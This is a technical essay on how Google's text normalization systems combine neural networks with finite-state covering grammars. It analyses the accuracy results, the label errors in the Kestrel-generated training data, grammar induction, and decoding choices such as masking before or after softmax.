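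All three failures involve rupees, which suggests a cause specific to that currency. The word list may have had a faulty entry, or rupees may have been so rare in the training data that the network gave the right words almost no probability and the program never considered them. Zhang and colleagues later added a list of case-by-case overrides to their system for errors like these.

In the published version of the work, *An RNN Model of Text Normalization*, Sproat and Jaitly (2017) wrote that the filter can help mitigate the errors but that challenges remain. In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, Sproat (2022) wrote that finite-state constraints had still not eliminated unrecoverable errors. He added that it is reasonably clear how to improve the constraints, because engineers understand finite-state technology well and have many tools for it.

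### Why the Russian scores fell

In Russian, the filter seemed to make the network worse, with 24 more errors on measures and 6 more on money. Sproat and Jaitly looked at the 50 cases that the scoring counted as correct without the filter and wrong with it, and found that very few were real mistakes.

In 34 of the 50 cases, Kestrel had wrongly labelled a well-formed measure as silence. The network had learned from Kestrel's labels, so without the filter it also produced silence, which was scored as correct. The filter forced it to read the measure aloud, which was scored as an error.

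Correcting these 34 labels would be enough to reverse the result. The table shows the accuracy for Russian measures and money combined:

| Labels | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| As Kestrel produced them | 87.2% | 84.9% |
| With the 34 labels corrected | 84.5% | 87.5% |

The second row assumes that all 34 filtered readings had the right case endings. If some did not, the filtered score would be a little lower than 87.5%.

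Nearly all of the other 16 cases come from grammatical mistakes in the Wikipedia text. For example, one contributor wrote "47 292 долларов" ("47,292 dollars"), with "dollars" in the genitive plural. Russian requires the genitive singular, "доллара", after a number that ends in 2. Kestrel's internal record of the amount does not keep the writer's ending, so Kestrel adds the correct one.

The network learned from Kestrel's labels to make the same corrections. The filter's grammar does not allow "долларов" to become "доллара", so the filtered network read the word as written. Sproat and Jaitly argue that this is right, because a text-to-speech system shouldn't correct the grammar of its input. Some listeners might prefer the correction, but the meaning is the same either way, so the uncorrected readings are at worst recoverable errors.

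In addition to these 50 cases, Sproat and Jaitly count 67 in which the filter clearly improved the output. For example, the network alone read "10 кН" (ten kilonewtons) as "ten kiloliters", and the filter corrected the unit. Sproat later reported similar results for a newer Russian grammar, which mostly corrected silly errors, such as reading "100 mm" as "one hundred kilometers".

The score fell even though the filter improved 67 readings and made at most 50 worse. The paper doesn't explain this, but its totals imply that at least 43 of the 67 improved readings still counted as errors. Without the filter, 1,121 measures and sums of money matched Kestrel's labels. With it, 1,095 did, which is 26 fewer. Since the filter lost at most 50 matches, it can have gained at most 24 from the 67 improvements.

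The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that many of these readings had the right number and unit but the wrong case ending. The scoring requires every word to match the label exactly. The filtered reading of "10 кН" is in the genitive. If Kestrel's label was in the nominative, "ten kilonewtons" would have counted as an error, just like "ten kiloliters", even though a listener would now hear the right unit.

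Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a later Russian test. Without a grammar, their network read "200" as "null". With one, it produced "two hundred", but in a different grammatical case from the label. Most of the errors that remained in plain Russian numbers with the grammar were case mismatches like this. Faulty labels could also account for some of the 43.

### Testing a grammar against Kestrel's labels

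The 34 labels are part of a larger problem. Kestrel's labels were wrong for an estimated 2.1% of Russian tokens. On the standard Russian test, the network with the smaller training set disagreed with Kestrel on 0.6% of tokens. Even if Kestrel was wrong every time they disagreed, the network must have repeated Kestrel's mistakes on the remaining 1.5%. So it copied at least about 70% of these mistakes, and the scoring counted every copy as correct. The exact share is uncertain because the 2.1% comes from a small sample.

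Many of Kestrel's mistakes follow a pattern, so the network can learn them. A separately written grammar doesn't share these patterns, and whenever it keeps the network from copying a mistake, the score goes down, which puts the filter at a disadvantage. Random mistakes would lower both scores about equally, because the network could not learn them. The effect is probably much smaller in English, where far fewer of Kestrel's labels were wrong.

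One way around the problem is to have people judge the tokens on which the two versions differ, as Sproat and Jaitly did for 117 Russian cases. The filter was clearly better in 67, and in another 34 it read out a measure that the network alone had skipped. In most of the remaining 16, which version is better depends on whether a voice should correct the writer's grammar. These judgments favor the filter much more than the scores do. However, Sproat and Jaitly were judging their own filter, and they don't say whether they knew which version had produced each reading.

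Human checking also made a large difference in later work. Zhang and colleagues checked 4,330 apparent errors on annotator-corrected English text and found that 2,794 were not errors. Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg (2022), in *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization*, found many errors in the Google examples they wanted for a test set, and corrected these by hand before reusing the examples.

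Even if the labels were correct, these scores would not distinguish harmless errors from unrecoverable ones. The filter is meant to prevent unrecoverable errors, so the most useful result would be the number of such errors with and without it. Sproat and Jaitly did not report this for any of the four tests.

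## Google's 2019 system, learning the grammar from examples

Most of the English errors that got past the 2016 filter involved inputs its grammar did not cover. A larger grammar would catch more of them and could also cover dates, plain numbers and other classes, but somebody would have to write it for every language. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a way to learn most of the grammar from pairs of written and spoken forms. These pairs can be the same examples that train the network, so the grammar needs little extra labelling.

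Numbers come first, because dates, measures and sums of money all contain them.

### Number names from 300 examples

The method for numbers comes from Gorman and Sproat. Google already had hand-written number grammars for about 70 languages. A linguist could write an easy one in a day, but others took days or weeks. The grammars often contained errors that were hard to find, and the new method exposed several old bugs in them.

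The method needs a speaker of the language to list its basic number words and their values, such as "twenty" for 20 and "hundred" for 100. Most languages have at most a few dozen of these, though a Russian list must include every inflected form. The speaker must also give the full names of about 300 numbers. Gorman and Sproat used the numbers up to 200 and 100 others chosen to cover a wide variety of patterns. The speaker doesn't need training in linguistics and only has to answer questions like "How do you say 23?"

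The method then has to infer how the language builds long number names from the basic words. Most languages do this by adding and multiplying. "Three thousand two hundred fifty four" means 3 × 1,000 + 2 × 100 + 50 + 4, but the name leaves out the plus and times signs, so the method has to recover them. The French name for 97, "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", is literally "four twenty ten seven", which means 4 × 20 + 10 + 7.

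It looks at the digits and the words separately. For the digits, a transducer that works for all languages lists ways to break down 97, including:

- 90 + 7
- 80 + 10 + 7
- 4 × 20 + 10 + 7

For the words, another transducer lists the ways to combine 4, 20, 10 and 7 in that order. With a plus or a times sign in each of the three gaps, there are eight:

| Combination | Value |
|---|---|
| 4 + 20 + 10 + 7 | 41 |
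| 4 + 20 + 10 × 7 | 94 |
| **4 × 20 + 10 + 7** | **97** |
| 4 × 20 + 10 × 7 | 150 |
| 4 + 20 × 10 + 7 | 211 |
| 4 × 20 × 10 + 7 | 807 |
| 4 + 20 × 10 × 7 | 1,404 |
| 4 × 20 × 10 × 7 | 5,600 |

Only 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 is on both lists, so this is the structure of the French name. Parentheses allow more combinations, such as 4 × (20 + 10) + 7 = 127, but none of them gives 97 in a different way.

Zhang and colleagues write this step as:

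```
P = π_output[i ∘ L] ∩ π_input[A⁻¹ ∘ o]
```

- i is the spoken name, "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", and o is the digit string, 97.
- L is a transducer from French number words to every arithmetic expression they could stand for.
- A is a transducer from a digit string to the expressions with that value. A⁻¹ is the same machine with its input and output labels swapped, so it maps an expression to its value.
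- ∘ is composition, and π_output and π_input are projections onto the output and input side.
- ∩ is intersection, which keeps only the strings that both sides accept.
- P is the set of expressions that remain, usually just one.

The left half of the formula produces the combinations in the table, and the right half produces the ways to break down 97.

The method turns the result into rules. In this case, 4 followed by 20 can form a product, and a product followed by 10 and 7 can form a sum. The rules from all the examples make up a grammar G, which accepts only expressions built the way French builds them. The complete number reader is:

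```
C = L ∘ G ∘ A⁻¹
```

L turns the words into all their possible expressions, G keeps those with a French structure, and A⁻¹ computes the value, so C maps words to digits. Swapping the input and output labels on every arrow of C gives the digits-to-words mapping that a text-to-speech system needs.

Some examples are ambiguous. "Two hundred two" could be 2 × 100 + 2 or 2 + 100 × 2, since both equal 202. The method ignores such examples and learns the pattern from others, such as "three hundred two", where 3 + 100 × 2 would equal 203, not 302.

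Many combinations never occur in only 300 examples, so the method can group number words into classes, such as digits, teens and powers of ten. If the examples include "thirteen thousand" and "fourteen million", the grammar also accepts "fourteen thousand" and "thirteen million". But classes can be too broad. If the method generalized 4 × 20 to "any digit times any multiple of ten", the French grammar would also allow "trois-vingts" (three twenties) for 60, where modern French uses "soixante". *Data-Driven Parametric Text Normalization* (Ritchie, Mahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the method, with settings that developers can adjust by hand for languages that count in twenties.

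Gorman and Sproat tested the method on 1,000 random numbers each in English, Georgian, Khmer and Russian. After learning from 300 examples, it never produced a number with the wrong value. Its only errors were wrong word forms in 0.2% of the Russian numbers. Two neural networks trained on 300 Russian examples got fewer than one number in a thousand right, although one of them made no errors after training on 9,000. Sproat reported that by May 2018 Google was using the method to build number grammars for 200 languages and had finished about 40.

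### From one date to a general rule

Arithmetic is not enough for dates, which contain words such as "the" and "of" that match nothing in the written form. Zhang and colleagues handle dates in two steps. First, hand-written rules convert the date into a standard record, or markup. "Jan 4, 1999" becomes:

```
date|month:1|day:4|year:1999|
```

Most of these rules work for many languages, because numeric dates look similar everywhere and only three orders of day, month and year are common. Zhang and colleagues took the rules from Kestrel.

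The second step turns the markup into words, and this is the part that the system learns. One training example pairs the markup above with "January the fourth nineteen ninety nine". To learn from it, the system has to find out which part of the markup each word came from. It has a small transducer for each type of part:

- Cardinal numbers turn 4 into "four".
- Ordinal numbers turn 4 into "fourth". The system learns these in the same way as cardinals.
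- Months turn `month:1` into "January".
- Years turn 1999 into "nineteen ninety nine".
- A markup transducer deletes labels such as `date|`.
- An edit transducer can insert or delete any characters.

Each transducer puts tags around the span it handles. The system can chain the transducers in any order, and it searches for the cheapest chain that turns the markup into the spoken form. Tags have a small cost, and each inserted or deleted character has a large one. This is the cheapest chain for the example:

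```
date|      →  (nothing)              markup
month:1    →  January                month
|day:      →  (nothing)              markup
(nothing)  →  the                    edit
4          →  fourth                 ordinal
|year:     →  (nothing)              markup
1999       →  nineteen ninety nine   year
|          →  (nothing)              markup
```

The table compares this chain with some alternatives. The penalties are invented, with 1 for each tagged span and 100 for each edited character, not counting spaces.

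| Chain | Tagged spans | Edited characters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain above | 8 | 3 | 308 |
| 1999 as two cardinals, 19 and 99 | 9 | 3 | 309 |
| 4 as the cardinal "four", then an inserted "th" | 9 | 5 | 509 |
| Delete all the markup and insert all the words | 1 | 63 | 6,301 |

The last chain would work for any pair of strings, so the system could learn nothing general from it. The system rules it out by penalizing edits heavily. It also penalizes tags slightly, which favors longer spans, so it treats 1999 as one year rather than two numbers.

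Zhang and colleagues give the search as:

```
P = ShortestPath[[i ∘ Map] ∘ π_input[D ∘ o]]
```

Here i is the markup and o is the spoken form. Map is the transducer that applies the tagging transducers in any order, any number of times. D deletes tags so that the tagged output of Map can match the plain words in o. P is now the single path with the lowest weight.

The system then replaces each tagged span, except for the markup and the edits, with the name of its class. "January" becomes MONTH, "fourth" becomes ORDINAL and "nineteen ninety nine" becomes YEAR. The spoken side of the rule is now "MONTH the ORDINAL YEAR". Finally, the system replaces MONTH with the whole month transducer, and does the same for the other classes.

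The rule now also works for "Mar 5, 2012", whose markup is `date|month:3|day:5|year:2012|`. The month transducer gives "March", the rule adds "the", and the ordinal transducer gives "fifth". For the year, the English grammar allows both "twenty twelve" and "two thousand twelve", so the lattice holds two readings of the date and the network picks one.

The covering grammar combines all the rules the system finds this way, except those that occur fewer than 50 times in the training data. This minimum removes accidental rules, rules that do not generalize well, and word orders that the language does not use. Wu and colleagues' universal grammar allowed "PM three thirty" in English, but a learned grammar would include that order only if it appeared often enough in English examples.

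A fixed minimum is stricter for rare classes. If 10 million English tokens have the same mix as the standard test text, they contain about 300,000 dates but only about 3,900 sums of money. A date pattern is then kept if it accounts for one date in 6,000, while a money pattern has to account for about one sum in 80. The minimum also doesn't filter out mistakes that Kestrel makes regularly.

### Moving the month in front of the day

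The spoken order of a date can differ from the written one, as when "15/03/2000" is read as "March the fifteenth two thousand". A finite-state transducer would have to output "March" before it reached the month, so it would have to guess the month and check the guess later. As with the currency signs in the 2016 grammar, this requires a separate copy of the day states for each of the 12 months.

Zhang and colleagues use a pushdown transducer, which is a finite-state transducer with a stack. A stack is a memory in which the machine can place a symbol on top and later remove it. In practice, some arrows carry opening and closing brackets, and a path counts only if its brackets match. With a separate pair of brackets for each month, the machine handles "15/03/2000" as follows:

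1. Before the day, it inserts `month:3` and opens the bracket for March.
2. It processes the day as usual.
3. After the day, it deletes the original `month:3` and closes the bracket for March.

A path that selects April in step 1 has the wrong bracket open in step 3 and fails, so all 12 months can share one set of day states.

A machine with a stack can recognize some languages that no finite-state machine can, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. This use doesn't need that extra power. Zhang and colleagues note that a pushdown transducer is equivalent to a finite-state one if the set of items to reorder is finite, as it is with months.

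During learning, the system tries both orders of day and month and uses the lowest-weight path to find which order matches the spoken form. Times and sums of money need similar reordering, as do measures and fractions in some languages.

The approach fails for dates in ISO format, which puts the year first. To read "2000/05/06" as "May the sixth two thousand", the machine would have to move either the year to the end, which would take a pair of brackets for each of thousands of possible years, or the month and day to the front, which would take a pair for each of the 365 combinations. Zhang and colleagues considered both impractical, so their system does not support this reading.

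### What the coverage figure leaves out

A filter should never exclude the correct reading. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured the grammar's coverage on text that they had not used for training:

```
coverage = (sum of I_i over all i in x) / |x|
```

Here x is the set of test tokens for which the grammar produces at least one reading, and |x| is the number of such tokens. I_i is 1 if the grammar's readings of token i include the correct one, and 0 otherwise.

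| | Tokens in the test | Tokens the grammar matched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 10 million | about 500,000 | about 99% |
| Russian | about 10 million | about 400,000 | about 99.5% |

Coverage excludes tokens that the grammar can't read, so a grammar that could read only "2kg" would have perfect coverage. The measure would also have missed most of the gaps that caused trouble in 2016. Sproat estimates that 7% to 9% of Wikipedia tokens need normalization. The English grammar matched 5% of all tokens, so it probably covered at most 55% to 70% of the tokens that need normalization.

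Coverage also doesn't measure how many wrong readings a grammar allows. A grammar that allowed every string for every token would have 100% coverage but prevent no errors.

The missing 1% in English amounts to about 5,000 tokens for which the grammar produced some readings but not the correct one. On these tokens the filter forces an error, even if the network alone would have been right. They make up only 0.05% of the text, but that is about a quarter of the English network's error rate without the filter, which was about 0.2% of tokens.

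"Correct" means that a reading agrees with Kestrel, so some of the 5,000 may be errors in the labels. Other errors may go uncounted because the grammar was also learned from Kestrel's labels. For example, Kestrel misreads Russian years as cardinal numbers often enough to pass the minimum of 50, and if the grammar includes this misreading, allowing it counts as correct.

### How "4 Kg" became "four grams"

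In one case, the learned grammar allowed the kind of error it was meant to prevent. With the grammar switched on, the system read "4 Kg" in the English test set from the Kaggle competition as "four grams", which is fluent but wrong by a factor of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an error in induction, the step that learns rules from examples.

The paper doesn't show the faulty rule, but the lattice for "4 Kg" must have contained "four grams", since the network could not have chosen it otherwise. A rule that deletes the "K" and reads the remaining "g" as a unit would have this effect. Such rules are possible because the edit transducer can delete any character, with a penalty. It needs to do this to handle words like "the", which can be missing without changing the meaning, but deleting the "K" turns kilograms into grams.

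The coverage figure might not show such a rule, because the token would count as covered if the lattice also contained "four kilograms". A better check would be to read the learned rules by hand and look for edits that delete part of a unit or a number. The minimum count makes this easier by leaving fewer rules to read.

### What people still write by hand

Zhang and colleagues say that the grammars can "largely be learned from data", but several parts still come from people:

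| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Basic number words and their values | hand-written list |
| Structure of number names | learned from about 300 examples |
| Digit-by-digit readings | hand-written rule that uses the learned number names |
| Names of months and units | hand-written lists |
| English years | hand-written grammar |
| Written form to markup | hand-written rules, partly from Kestrel |
| Markup to words | learned from labelled text |
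| Overrides for particular errors | hand-written list or grammar |

The hand-written grammar for years is about a page long. English needs it because years like 1908 ("nineteen o eight") are not read like ordinary numbers. The rules for turning measures into markup also include grammars that a colleague had written to extract information from text.

The largest remaining requirement is labelled text, because a new language has no Kestrel to produce it. A team that needs this data anyway to train a neural network can get the grammar with little extra work. The method is of little use beyond number names to a team that can't get the data.

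Ritchie and colleagues object that neural networks with covering grammars still need a large amount of labelled data, as well as filters for each language. Their system keeps the number method with its 300 examples, but for the other classes it uses templates rather than learning from labelled text. Ritchie, Sproat and colleagues (2019) introduced these templates in *Unified Verbalization for Speech Recognition & Synthesis Across Languages*. A template has settings for differences between languages, such as whether the currency symbol comes before or after the number.

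A native speaker supplies the settings by filling in a questionnaire. For example, the speaker answers "How do you say '-1'?" and then "Which part of this is '-'?" to show where the language puts the word for "minus".

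## Google's 2019 system, applying the grammar during decoding

Once the grammar has produced a lattice of readings for a token, the decoder follows the lattice and the network in parallel, one word at a time. Zhang and colleagues call this on-the-fly intersection.

### Following two automata in step

The two acceptors to intersect are the lattice and the network. The network's state is the set of numbers that the decoder holds after the words so far. From each state, every word in the vocabulary is an arrow to a new state, with the word's negative log probability as its weight. Each sequence of words leads to its own state, and sequences can be any length, so this automaton has infinitely many states. A program can't build them all in advance, but it can compute the few that the beam search visits.

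The lattice must first be deterministic, meaning no state has two arrows with the same label. Suppose the lattice for "3 kg" had two arrows labelled "three", one leading to "kilogram" and the other to "kilograms". After "three", the decoder would be in two lattice states at once, and the same partial output could take up two places in the beam. A standard algorithm merges such arrows, so every partial output leads to exactly one lattice state.

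Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the input "123" and a lattice that allows only "one two three" and "one twenty three". The network's candidates are listed with the best first:

| Step | Network's candidates | Lattice allows | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one, two, ten, nine | one | one |
| 2 | twenty, two, nine, ninety, zero, stop | two, twenty | twenty |
| 3 | two, three, grams, zero, stop | three | three |
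| 4 | eight, pounds, stop | stop | stop |

At the third step, the network ranks "two" highest, so greedy search without the lattice would have begun the output with "one twenty two".

The procedure needs little code. *Why not be Versatile?* (Stahlberg, Saunders and colleagues, 2018) describes translation software in which every component has one function that returns scores for the next word and another that updates its state once the decoder has chosen one. For a lattice, the first function lists the arrows leaving the current state, and the second follows the one for the chosen word. Sproat described a similar design at Google, where the beam search code is the same with or without a grammar.

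A lattice can also make the search space small enough to search completely. Stahlberg and colleagues tested this on Japanese–English translation, with lattices of 271 states on average. Greedy search missed the best-scoring translation in 67.9% of sentences, and a beam of 20 still missed it in 20.3%. A search that discards a partial translation only when it scores worse than the best complete one always finds the best-scoring translation, because further words can only lower the score. But the better search did not produce better translations, which suggests that the problem was the network's scoring. Lattices for single tokens are usually far smaller, so a complete search would take little computation there too.

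In translation, restricting a network to a lattice can help or hurt. In *Syntactically Guided Neural Machine Translation* (2016), Stahlberg, Hasler and colleagues used lattices from an older, grammar-based translation system. The lattices raised a single network's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, from 19.5 to 20.3. But they lowered the score of several networks combined from 21.8 to 21.4. A translation lattice often lacks the best translation, so it can hurt a stronger model more. A lattice for "3 kg" is much more likely to be complete.

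### Why the order of masking and renormalizing matters

At each step, the network computes a raw score for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The decoder can mask the forbidden words before or after softmax. If it masks them before, the sum covers only the allowed words, so their probabilities add up to one. This is the same as masking after softmax and then renormalizing, and Zhang and colleagues write that the 2016 filter worked this way.

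They show the problem with the two readings of "123". The network gives both "one two three" and "one twenty three" a probability of 0.4 before the stop mark. It then gives the stop mark 0.5 after the first and 0.9 after the second. The complete readings therefore have these probabilities:

- "one two three": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- "one twenty three": 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The second reading should win. The paper gives only the products of 0.4, so the steps before the stop mark in this table are one invented way to arrive at them:

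| Step | "one two three", full vocabulary | "one two three", masked first | "one twenty three", full vocabulary | "one twenty three", masked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "two" or "twenty" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "three" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| stop | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Masking first turns a clear preference into a tie. Wherever the lattice leaves only one option, renormalizing raises that option's probability to 1, however unlikely it was before. In this example, all the evidence for "one twenty three" is in the probability of the stop mark, and renormalizing removes that evidence.

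The distortion can also reverse the ranking. If the network gave "two" a probability of 0.55 and "twenty" 0.45, masking first would put "one two three" ahead of "one twenty three" by 0.55 to 0.45. With the full vocabulary, "one twenty three" would still lead by 0.324 to 0.22.

The correct probability of each reading is its probability given that the output is one of the two. The total is 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56, so "one two three" gets 0.20 / 0.56, or about 0.36, and "one twenty three" gets 0.36 / 0.56, or about 0.64. A decoder that applies softmax before masking works with 0.20 and 0.36, which don't add up to one. Beam search still ranks the readings correctly, because dividing both numbers by 0.56 would not change their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply softmax before masking with networks they trained without a grammar. The same distortion arises when a model samples words at random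 instead of searching for the best output.

The paper also lists a third output, "one two three four", with a probability of 0.3 before the stop mark. That figure can't be right, because "one two three" has a probability of 0.4 and is followed by the stop mark half the time, which leaves at most 0.2 for anything longer. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the lattice excludes this output.

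Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the order of masking and normalizing changed their results. Stahlberg and colleagues found a small effect in their 2016 translation experiments. Normalizing over only the allowed words gave a BLEU score of 21.45, compared with 21.87 for the full vocabulary. They tried the smaller set because computing probabilities for 50,000 words at every step is slow. Masking first would save little time in the English text normalization network, which outputs only about 1,000 different words.

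### Using the grammar in training as well

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the grammar applied. For each training token that the grammar matches, these networks distribute probability only among the words that the lattice allows. Masking has to come first during training because Sproat considers the alternative, dividing by the total probability of all the readings in the lattice, infeasible.

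Masking first is safe here because the network is trained under the same rule that applies during decoding. The stop mark always has a probability of 1 after "one two three", so training cannot change the probability at that point. It instead adjusts the probabilities at the second word, where more than one option is allowed. If 64% of the examples in some context read "one twenty three", the network learns to give "twenty" a probability of about 0.64.

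The drawback is that the network can't learn from a training example if the lattice lacks the labelled reading, because the label then has a probability of zero. Given the grammar's coverage, training sets of about 10 million tokens would lose roughly 5,000 examples in English and 2,000 in Russian. These are few, but losing them means the network gets no practice with readings that the grammar lacks. Losing an example is helpful if its label is wrong, as when Kestrel labels a Russian measure as silence.

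Constrained training can also save effort because the network doesn't have to learn which words are impossible. Sproat reported in May 2018 that constrained training had reduced the overall error rate by 16.7%, but the results published a year later show no such reduction.

### Overall accuracy

These tests also used a new network, which processes the whole sentence once and reuses the result for each token, whereas the 2016 design starts again for every token. In English, this made it 1.4 times as fast and reduced errors from 0.21% to 0.16% of tokens. A faster version first picks out the tokens that need normalization and runs the slower part of the network only on those. It was four times as fast as the 2016 design, but it also had to split the text into tokens itself, and it got 2.25% of English sentences wrong instead of 1.80%.

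Zhang and colleagues tested the grammar on the standard test texts and on the much larger Kaggle test sets, which have about a million tokens each. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the network without a grammar.

| Test | Measure | No grammar | Grammar in decoding only | Grammar in training and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, standard | All tokens | 99.84% | 99.84% | 99.84% |
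| | Semiotic classes | 98.30% | 98.36% | 98.56%* |
| | Sentences | 98.20% | 98.24% | 98.17% |
| English, Kaggle | All tokens | 99.17% | 99.22%* | 99.20%* |
| | Semiotic classes | 90.08% | 90.69%* | 90.71%* |
| | Sentences | 89.58% | 90.09% | 89.87% |
| Russian, standard | All tokens | 99.65% | 99.64% | 99.62% |
| | Semiotic classes | 97.17% | 97.19% | 97.01% |
| | Sentences | 95.62% | 95.58% | 95.26% |
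| Russian, Kaggle | All tokens | 99.01% | 99.01%* | 98.94%* |
| | Semiotic classes | 94.09% | 94.12%* | 94.17%* |
| | Sentences | 89.02% | 89.03% | 88.13% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is best to use the grammar only in decoding. Constrained training did slightly better on the semiotic classes in three of the four tests, but it got fewer sentences right in all four. On the Russian Kaggle set, it got about 600 more of the 70,000 sentences wrong than the network without a grammar.

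The researchers suspect that constrained networks fit their training examples too closely. In the table's results for the Russian Kaggle test, constrained training raised accuracy on the semiotic classes but lowered it overall, so the extra errors must be in ordinary words and punctuation, which the grammar mostly does not cover.

### Gains and losses by class

With the grammar in decoding only, the effect differed widely between classes. This table shows accuracy on the Kaggle sets:

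| Class | English, no grammar | English, with grammar | Russian, no grammar | Russian, with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | 73.3% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Money | 89.8% | 92.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Cardinal numbers | 98.8% | 99.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Dates | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Decimals | 98.9% | 98.9% | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| Telephone numbers | 88.5% | 88.5% | 95.5% | 93.4% |

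The largest gain, on English measures, is due in large part to a change in the data. In the training text, Kestrel treated "5 kilograms" as two tokens, a number and an ordinary word. By the time Google prepared the Kaggle test, Kestrel treated it as one measure. Few training tokens contained both a number and a spelled-out unit, so the network's accuracy on measures in the Kaggle test was far below the 97.2% it reached on the standard test. On the standard test, the grammar raised accuracy to 97.9%, a difference of one measure out of 142.

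Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the Kaggle test unfair, but they point out that new text often differs from the training data. A grammar can help then because it doesn't need many examples of a format. One rule allowing "kilograms" after a number covers every amount.

They also counted errors among the tokens for which the two versions gave different outputs:

| Class | English, no grammar | English, with grammar | Russian, no grammar | Russian, with grammar |
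|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | 453 | 75 | 38 | 29 |
| Cardinal numbers | 49 | 15 | 73 | 36 |
| Dates | 24 | 4 | 33 | 3 |
| Money | 18 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Digit strings | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinal numbers | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Decimals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 550 | 101 | 158 | 81 |

Excluding measures, the grammar still reduced the English errors in this table from 97 to 26, so the tokenization change does not explain the whole gain. But the table leaves out tokens that both versions got wrong in the same way. The accuracy figures imply that the English test had about 2,500 measures and that both versions made the same error on about 210 of them.

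The counts also understate the improvement, because many of the errors that remain with the grammar are harmless. In every row of this table, the scoring marks both outputs as wrong:

| Input | Network alone | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | forty five millimeters | forty five minute |
| 10000 | one thousand | one o o o o |
| PKR 60 billion | six hundred billion euros | sixty billion rupees |
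| 1 May, 3272 | one million May third twenty two | the first of May three thousand two hundred seventy two |
| £4 (Russian) | four four | four pounds sterling, with a wrong case ending |

In each case, the grammar's version is at worst clumsy. Zhang and colleagues found only one unrecoverable error among the 75 English measure errors that remained with the grammar. The system read "4 Kg" as "four grams" because of a faulty learned rule.

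The output "one o o o o" for "10000" shows the problem with a grammar that allows too much. The lattice contained both "ten thousand" and the digit-by-digit reading, and the network picked the wrong one. This is probably because the network on its own reads the number as "one thousand", so it gives "one" a high probability as the first word. In the lattice, only the digit-by-digit reading starts with "one". A grammar that excluded this reading for round numbers would have forced the right answer.

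The two losses in Russian are statistically significant. All seven errors on decimals were wrong case endings, so a listener would still have heard the right number. The drop for telephone numbers is harder to judge because the paper doesn't explain it and leaves telephone numbers out of its count of differing outputs, which is supposed to cover every class where the versions differ.

On the standard Russian test, the grammar appeared to add four errors, mostly because Kestrel had again labelled numbers and measures, such as "80%", as silence. Accuracy on sums of money fell from 89.5% to 84.2%, but that is a difference of one error, since the test appears to contain only 19 of them.

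### The human-corrected test

To avoid Kestrel's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues also had people correct its output on English Wikipedia sentences. Three annotators corrected each file independently, and the majority decided. If all three disagreed on a token, trained linguists at Google reviewed the whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained a network and a grammar on 2.5 million of these tokens and tested them on another 540,000.

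In this test, the grammar reduced errors from 4,410 to 4,330, or from 0.82% to 0.80% of tokens. It affected only 80 tokens, and in all 80 it corrected an unrecoverable error, such as reading "€90 million" as "ninety million dollars".

This is the clearest evidence that the grammar works as intended. The gain is only 0.02 percentage points, but it means one fewer unrecoverable error for every 6,750 tokens. A text-to-speech system would read that many tokens in a few encyclopedia articles.

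The grammar's 80 corrections amount to about 5% of the 1,536 errors that remained after Zhang and colleagues removed the cases that were not really errors. They don't report how many of the 1,536 were unrecoverable, but "the third" for "II", "Sunday" for "but", and "the fourth" for the "Ib" in "Excalibur Ib projectiles" clearly were.

The grammar did not handle these inputs. Roman numerals would be fairly easy to add, with readings such as "two" and "the second" for "II". Ordinary words are harder, because the grammar would need a rule for every word that the network might misread, and nobody can predict which words those are. *NeMo Inverse Text Normalization* (2021), a paper on a rule-based system from NVIDIA, objects that such hybrids in general fall back on the network wherever a grammar is missing, so the number of unrecoverable errors depends largely on what the grammars cover.

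### Remedies without a grammar

A purely neural remedy would avoid the coverage problem. Zhang and colleagues tried one called reconstruction loss, which comes from machine translation. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, added a second network that tries to recover the source sentence from the decoder's internal states. Training then maximizes:

```
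log P(translation | source) + λ · log R(source | decoder states)
```

P is the usual probability of the translation, R is the probability that the second network recovers the source, and λ sets the balance between them. If the decoder ignores part of the source, R falls. After training, the second network can also re-rank the candidates from the beam search.

In Chinese–English translation with a beam of 10, the method raised the BLEU score from 30.65 to 31.17 when Tu and colleagues used it only in training, and to 31.73 when they also used it for re-ranking. The share of source words left out of the translation fell from 18.2% to 16.2%.

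Unrecoverable errors in text normalization seem like a natural target, since nobody could recover "45 km" from "thirty five kilometers". But when Zhang and colleagues added the reconstruction loss, it made no significant difference:

| Kaggle test | Measure | Without reconstruction loss | With reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | All tokens | 99.17% | 99.15% |
| English | Semiotic classes | 90.08% | 90.10% |
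| English | Sentences | 89.58% | 89.43% |
| Russian | All tokens | 99.01% | 99.01% |
| Russian | Semiotic classes | 94.09% | 94.10% |
| Russian | Sentences | 89.02% | 89.05% |

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the failure. It possibly happened because the second network works from the decoder's internal states rather than the words it outputs. The states could retain the digits 4 and 5 while the decoder still outputs "thirty five". Zhang and colleagues planned to test the method both in training alone and with re-ranking, but they report only one set of results and don't say which of the two they came from. They also didn't count unrecoverable errors separately, so a small reduction in them could have gone unnoticed.

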